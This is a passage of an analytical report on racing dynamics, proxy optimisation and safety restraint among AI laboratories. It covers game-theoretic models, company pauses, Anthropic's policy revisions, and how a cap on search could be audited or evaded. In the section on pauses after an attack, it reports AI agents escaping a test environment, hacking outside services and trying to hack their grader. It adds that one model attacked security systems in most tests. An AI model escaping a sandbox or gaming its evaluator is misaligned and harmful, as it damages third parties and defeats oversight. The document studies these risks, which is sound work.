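The best-known model of this kind comes from an older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

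The parameter μ sets how much skill matters. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but little if they range from 0 to 10.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Finishing ahead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because the added risk matters to it only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and loss are equal when

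s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies these formulas to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1), for whom a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

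| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Teams know everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Danger falls steeply when skill matters more than risk-taking. It also falls as enmity decreases: two ignorant teams with μ = 1 take full precautions if e drops to 0.5. Additional teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a large field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

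In the model, development is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to full safety, so it takes more risk when the runner-up is close behind. When enmity is low, this can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

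*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team that skips precautions reaches the goal sooner, and that the danger comes afterwards. The model therefore fits a laboratory that usually finds better results by searching more, but occasionally finds a harmful one. It doesn't fit the case of an exploitable proxy, where a laboratory that doesn't cap its search gets a worse result, and would cap it out of self-interest if it knew this. A noisy proxy resembles a high μ, because extra search then makes little difference to who wins.

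The model also makes teams bear more of the harm than they might in practice. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team's payoff in a disaster is zero, so a disaster affects all teams equally. A team that could cause a disaster and keep some of its winnings would take fewer precautions.

Later models spread the race over many rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), safe development is slower and more expensive, and the chance of a disaster grows with the number of rounds in which the winner skipped precautions. If a disaster happens, the teams that took risks lose all their benefits. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a related model and finds that when the race is long, unsafe teams become rare if either disaster or discovery is likely enough. But a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe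 team, which then wins. Persuading most rivals to adopt a cap may therefore do little to help the laboratories that agree.

People and AI systems have also played such races as games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human participants, and its title states the result. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the players were language models. A safe move advanced a company by 1 step at a cost, while an unsafe move advanced it by 1.5 steps but added to the risk of a setback that only the winner could suffer. According to the paper's full title, the models adopted extreme policies and people varied more. A laboratory might therefore want to set its own cap rather than let its research agents decide how hard to compete.

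Rivals might also reach a self-enforcing agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard can resume racing if it stops. When the rewards for leadership are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A similar pact for caps might have the leader share a better evaluator with a rival that agrees to search less. The rival would benefit from using the evaluator, and the leader could withhold the next version if the rival searched more than agreed.

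### Shortcuts that mostly look productive

Careless methods can spread even if no laboratory decides to be careless. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 academic laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate is

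α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

and at each time step it starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. More effort thus means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Laboratories can always publish a new positive result and never a new negative one.

After each step, one of the older laboratories closes. The simulation then picks ten laboratories at random, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff, mostly from publications, founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes. No laboratory in the model cheats or tries to publish more. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 80 percent and let effort vary, effort still fell towards its minimum over a million steps.

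The table uses their formulas to compare a laboratory at the starting level of effort with one at the minimum, before any replications.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| True findings per 100 steps | 5 | 8 |
| False findings per 100 steps | 3 | 60 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

The shortcut raises apparent performance far more than true performance. Publications increase almost ninefold, while true findings increase by 60 percent. True findings increase only because the careless laboratory runs more studies and the model holds statistical power fixed. The extra work would benefit science if the harm from a false finding were less than about a nineteenth of the benefit from a true one, which seems unlikely if other researchers have to find out which findings are true.

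This resembles the game in which judges award the prize by proxy score, with publications as the score. A careful laboratory loses because others copy its methods less often, even if no rival tries to beat it. Automated research could work similarly if engineers adopt whichever pipeline tops a benchmark and reuse its settings.

Smaldino and McElreath ran simulations in which half of all studies were replications and a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a publication if its result failed to replicate. Effort declined more slowly than without replication but still fell to its minimum. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average, but the best records still belonged to careless laboratories that had escaped detection. Because the model rewards the top performers, these careless laboratories passed on their methods.

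For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), Kohrt independently rebuilt the simulation from its written description, and the original authors joined later to discuss the results. The main findings held up, but the original program contained an error that stopped a laboratory's replication rate from affecting its success. In the corrected version, careless replications became so advantageous that they made up nearly all research after about 730,000 steps, before careless new studies took over. The false-positive rate still ended at 67 percent. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) accepted the error in their correction to the original paper and kept their conclusions.

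The model shows that incentives could produce bad methods, but not that they did. As supporting evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was only 24 percent and had not improved in six decades, despite repeated calls for larger studies. Other factors, such as the expense of recruiting participants, could explain at least some of this.

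Later studies tested ways to stop the decline. *Randomly auditing research labs*, a 2018 simulation, reproduced the fall in quality and then added random audits, which its full title describes as a potentially affordable remedy. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) modeled a funder that excludes laboratories whose false-positive rate exceeds a threshold and chooses at random among the rest. This reduced false discoveries effectively, particularly when journals also published more negative results and reviewed papers better.

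The lottery is a form of randomized selection, but the funder runs it and bears no competitive penalty for doing so. Smaldino and colleagues stress that a funding agency can act alone, whereas changing how universities hire would take a long time. The lottery depends on the funder's ability to measure rigour, because a threshold based on publications or benchmark scores would reward the same shortcuts as before.

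### Rivals who chase the same candidate

In all the models so far, a laboratory gains by searching at least as hard as its rivals, unless exploits or other costs intervene. It can also gain by choosing differently from them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

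If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires later has to take the runner-up from a ranking whose errors have already affected the first choice. With independent rankings, it can often hire its own favourite. It also benefits if the other firm uses a less accurate ranking, because that firm is then more likely to leave a good applicant behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under certain conditions each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

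The loss can be small. In one example with three applicants it is about 4 percent, and in another with three firms the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result also depends on how ranking errors are modeled. Under one standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

The more accurate algorithm raises each firm's true performance when it hires alone. The loss comes from two firms making the same mistakes and wanting the same person. A similar loss among research laboratories requires both a shared evaluator and a reason two laboratories can't fully benefit from the same idea, such as credit that goes to whoever publishes first.

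Suppose that two laboratories with the same models and proxy generate the same 100 ideas and rank them identically. If both pursue the same idea, each gets half its value, and an average idea is worth nothing. At ρ = 0.9, the top idea has an expected value of 2.26σ, so two laboratories that choose it get 1.13σ each on average. If one of them instead picks at random from the top ten, it collides with its rival one time in ten and gets 1.44σ on average. It gains from randomizing without any agreement, although its rival gains more, getting 2.14σ.

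If both laboratories pick at random, each gets 1.48σ, but either could do better by returning to the top idea. So each laboratory's best choice depends on what its rival does, unlike in the game with caps. The comparison is the same at any proxy accuracy.

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, works out how far such competition spreads people's choices. Imagine two producers choosing between a product worth 3 and one worth 2, who split the value if they choose the same one. If both always choose the better product, each gets 1.5. In equilibrium, each chooses it with probability p such that the two products pay equally well:

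3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2).

This gives p = 4/5 and an average payoff of 1.8. The best common strategy for the two is p = 3/5, which gives each an average payoff of 1.9. Raghavan proves more generally that adding competitors makes equilibrium choices more diverse, but still less diverse than would be best for everyone. The total value in equilibrium is always at least half the best possible.

He tested the model with small language models playing Scattergories, a word game that rewards valid answers nobody else gives. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi 3.5 only 68 percent. With more players, Phi 3.5 did better because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. A benchmark that tests one model at a time would not have shown this advantage. The experiment covered only 25 letter-and-category pairs, and the players could vary only how random their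 model's answers were.

Randomized selection can therefore be advantageous under competition, but it is an unreliable safeguard. In the two-product example, a producer still chooses the top-ranked option 80 percent of the time, which would be far too often if that option were an exploit. Raghavan's players also draw only one answer each, while a research pipeline draws more than one. The argument applies only where the market rewards novelty. A leaderboard that ranks every entry on one score gives a laboratory little reason to choose its second-best candidate.

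Other researchers doubt that shared algorithms do much damage. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that total welfare can improve dramatically when firms take their competitors into account instead of following a shared ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

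Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject several common objections to algorithmic monoculture but accept that using different algorithms can provide more information and encourage exploration. They suggest that everyone could use one algorithm that combines all the separate ones, if this is practical. Laboratories with different evaluators might similarly pool them, which would improve the proxy without limiting search. However, rivals may be unwilling to share an evaluator that gives them an advantage.

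### When a laboratory can act alone

A laboratory's best option is a limit that doesn't lower its chance of winning. Rescoring can be such a limit. If ρ = 0.3 and the error changes with every scoring, a laboratory that scores 100 candidates ten times each has about a 74 percent chance of beating a rival that scores 1,000 once. It should therefore rescore whatever its rivals do. The same is true of feedback limits that leave performance unchanged, as one-bit feedback apparently did in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues.

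Mild caps are also tolerable, though they may not achieve much. Stopping at 500 candidates instead of 1,000 lowers the chance of winning by about 1 percentage point with the noisy proxy, 9 or 10 with the accurate one, and 17 when judges go by proxy score. But if one candidate in 200 is an exploit, a search of 500 still has a 92 percent chance of finding one.

A laboratory with a large lead can adopt stricter caps with less risk of falling behind. Suppose it starts 3σ ahead of its rival in true value. Capping its next search at ten candidates lowers its chance of staying ahead by about 1 percentage point with the noisy proxy and 5 with the accurate one, compared with 10 and 46 points from an equal start. This agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can be as careful as its lead allows. The lead has to be in whatever the judges reward, so a cap may still put a laboratory with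 better research but a lower benchmark score at a serious disadvantage. The lead also has to last, and repeated capping reduces it.

A laboratory that caps optimization alone puts itself at a disadvantage when the race is close, the proxy is accurate and the prize goes to the highest score. It might still cap optimization to avoid harming other people, but its rivals have no reason to follow in any of these models. The people who award the prize are in a better position to act because they are not in the race. A funder can choose at random among sound proposals, and a leaderboard operator can limit how many variants each company tests.

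## What companies did when restraint was costly

No AI company seems to have announced a candidate cap as a safeguard against exploits, but companies have paused training, delayed models and promised to do so under certain conditions. These decisions give some idea of how a company would treat a cap, since in both cases it gives up progress that its rivals can still make. The evidence is only indirect, because a pause delays progress once, whereas a cap lowers the expected result of every honest search. A company can also get public credit for a pause, while outsiders would probably never notice a cap.

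### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. In earlier versions, the company said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. It now publishes safety recommendations for the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

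Three conditional promises replaced the old one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
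| Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant roughly that a model could produce in one year what would have taken two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

The first promise resembles the leader's behavior in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. None of the three promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with careless rivals. The second and third also require strong evidence of what rivals do in private. A rival's cap on candidates would leave very little such evidence, so Anthropic could rarely know that there was a cap to match.

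People disagree about how much the new version changed. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for it argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. The insider also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objects that the old text read as unconditional, and so considers the change massive. They can both be right, since a policy can be open to revision and still read as unconditional. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it paused alone while careless rivals pressed on, had not yet arisen. The revision is therefore good evidence of what a company will promise under competition, but not of competition forcing it to abandon an actual pause.

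The company later added some flexibility to pause alone, without obliging itself to do so. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the three promises do not cover.

Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

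### Pauses after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The incident was an extreme attempt at an exploit, and it harmed outsiders as well as OpenAI's own results.

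OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn higher scores, so it is a form of optimization against a proxy. OpenAI used the time to secure its training systems and expand its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run until August 28. It was still delaying some smaller experimental runs on September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards for its next model. Fortune reported that smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued.

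Some of the safety work may have improved the product. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack, and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried it, and still solved some tasks legitimately. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, so it is impossible to tell how much the two weeks contributed.

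Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. On August 31, the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (automatically scored training tasks) for several weeks.

These pauses fit the earlier model of harm to other people. A company that has just attacked outsiders by accident can expect to bear more of the harm from another failure, through lost customers or new laws, so it has more reason to be cautious even if its rivals do nothing. An exploit that quietly wastes another team's time doesn't give the company that reason.

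### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This time, the restraint did not follow an attack. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, after moving dozens earlier. For a research company, losing that many people from capability work could easily matter more than a six-week delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

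UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei warned that the delay could grow if security was still inadequate in January.

Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to limiting automated research. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post from Tech Trenches, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. Anthropic may simply be starting cautiously, but the difference would also make sense if a longer wait put the company at too great a disadvantage to rivals that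 did not wait.

### Whether anyone lost ground

Nobody has shown that any of these pauses changed a company's position. A convincing estimate of the effect would need the original schedule, the actual one and some idea of what rivals would have done in the meantime. Astra's planned release date was unclear even before the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training that summer, so comparing one with the other would tend to understate what each lost.

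Amodei does argue that restraint has weakened Anthropic's competitive position. He calls the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap, though some of the delayed work continued. Tech Trenches also quotes him as saying that holding back Mythos, another Anthropic model, from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the most direct claim of lost ground, but Amodei is an executive who wants credit for the sacrifice.

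Tech Trenches considers the sacrifice small. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two other models in November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow capability gains relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but a warning about possible losses does not establish that any occurred.

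Even a clear measurement would be of little use for predicting the effect of a severe candidate cap. A company can return to full speed after a pause, but a capped laboratory falls further behind in each round if gains accumulate. A laboratory might therefore be able to tolerate several pauses of this length but not a severe cap.

### What the companies want to coordinate

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so the evaluators can check whether a company follows its stated safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He calls this "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of a nonbinding open letter.

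Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. These commitments are voluntary. Amodei says some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A joint candidate cap could face the same difficulty.

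By November, Amodei was proposing federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. Mathur reports that the proposal would let regulators block training or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Unlike the voluntary commitments, these rules would be legally binding, but only if Congress passed them. Alberto reports that President Trump had rejected the first essay's call for a slowdown.

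In September, Mark Zuckerberg suggested instead that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. As in the earlier game, individual decisions like this are enough only when caution serves a company's own interests.

Others distrust the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would protect large companies from new competitors. The earlier game gives this objection some support. When two laboratories with a noisy proxy both adopt a cap, each gains 5 points because it spends less on search, whether or not anyone else benefits. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

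An agreement among American companies may also cover too few rivals. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. How much time safety research needs is very uncertain, but a cap that excludes one strong competitor leaves the participants with the same disadvantage as a laboratory that caps alone.

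### What an agreed cap would need

None of these proposals covers a candidate cap, and no published plan seems to explain how rivals would verify one. The difficulties have to be worked out from how research pipelines operate.

Suppose two laboratories agree to score no more than ten candidates per search. One could run 100 searches of ten candidates and keep the best of the 100 winners. This is the same as taking the best of 1,000, yet every search stays within the cap. The cap would therefore have to apply to the total number of candidates scored across all searches with the same goal, including those by different teams, and someone would have to decide which goals were the same.

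The laboratories would also have to agree on what counts as a candidate, since a single AlphaEvolve program could examine millions of constructions and agents can try out ideas before submitting one for official scoring. Counting only official submissions would let the laboratories do most of their search uncounted, but a rule that covered every idea would be impossible to apply.

If reruns with new random seeds do not count toward the cap, a laboratory can run each candidate 100 times and report the best score instead of the average. This raises the reported score by about 2.5 standard deviations of the seed noise without improving the candidate. If every rerun counts, the cap discourages the rescoring that makes a cap worthwhile when the proxy is noisy. A workable rule would probably exempt reruns only if the laboratory averaged all of them.

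Embedded evaluators could check some of this. If 5 percent of searches broke the cap, an evaluator who examined 60 at random from a complete log would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But a laboratory that wanted to cheat would leave those searches out of the log.

Computing records could reveal hidden searches only if each candidate needed a lot of computing. Scoring 990 extra candidates for five minutes each on one processor takes 82.5 processor-hours, which is about three seconds of a 100,000-processor cluster's capacity and too little for anyone to notice in the records. If each candidate instead needed 1,000 processors for a week, the extra search would occupy the whole cluster for almost ten weeks. A cap is therefore easiest to verify on large training runs, where the expense already discourages extra candidates, and hardest on the quick experiments that automated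 agents run by the thousand.

Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar definition problem, because the company decides which research counts as safety work. An evaluator could review those decisions, but would need to see the work itself and not depend on the company's goodwill. That independence may be hard to achieve. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

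### Publishing the number of candidates

A less restrictive option is for laboratories to search as much as they like but publish how many candidates they tried. This doesn't reduce the value of what they find. The count is published so that readers can discount results from long searches, and laboratories lose standing only to the extent that readers do so.

The backtests described earlier show how much the number of strategies tried can matter. Over five years of data, a single worthless trading strategy has about a 1 percent chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1, while the best of 45 independent worthless strategies has a 44 percent chance. An investor who knows how many strategies were tried can ask for better evidence when the number is large.

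The number of candidates a laboratory tried is useful when readers don't know how scores and true values are distributed, or when an exploit could pass for an excellent honest result. Where such exploits exist, the winner of a long search needs much closer inspection. The count doesn't help if readers know the distributions and both are normal, because the winner's expected true value is then ρσ times its standardized score, however many candidates there were.

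Rough counting also causes fewer problems under disclosure than under a cap. Under the normal model, reporting 500 candidates instead of 1,000 barely changes the top score that readers expect, so two laboratories could count somewhat differently without misleading readers much. But a laboratory that reported ten instead of 1,000 would hide more than half of the advantage, so laboratories could still benefit from large lies.

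Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the number of methods their agents tried for each alignment failure, even though these counts made the agents' wins over human researchers look less impressive.

A laboratory that reports a long search may still look worse than a rival that reports nothing. If readers treated a missing count as a sign of a long search, laboratories with short searches would have a reason to publish their counts, and a missing count would become more suspicious as more laboratories published. Journals and funders could speed this up by requiring a count with every result. A leaderboard operator such as Arena could count the models each laboratory tested on its site without relying on the laboratory's report, because it runs those tests itself.
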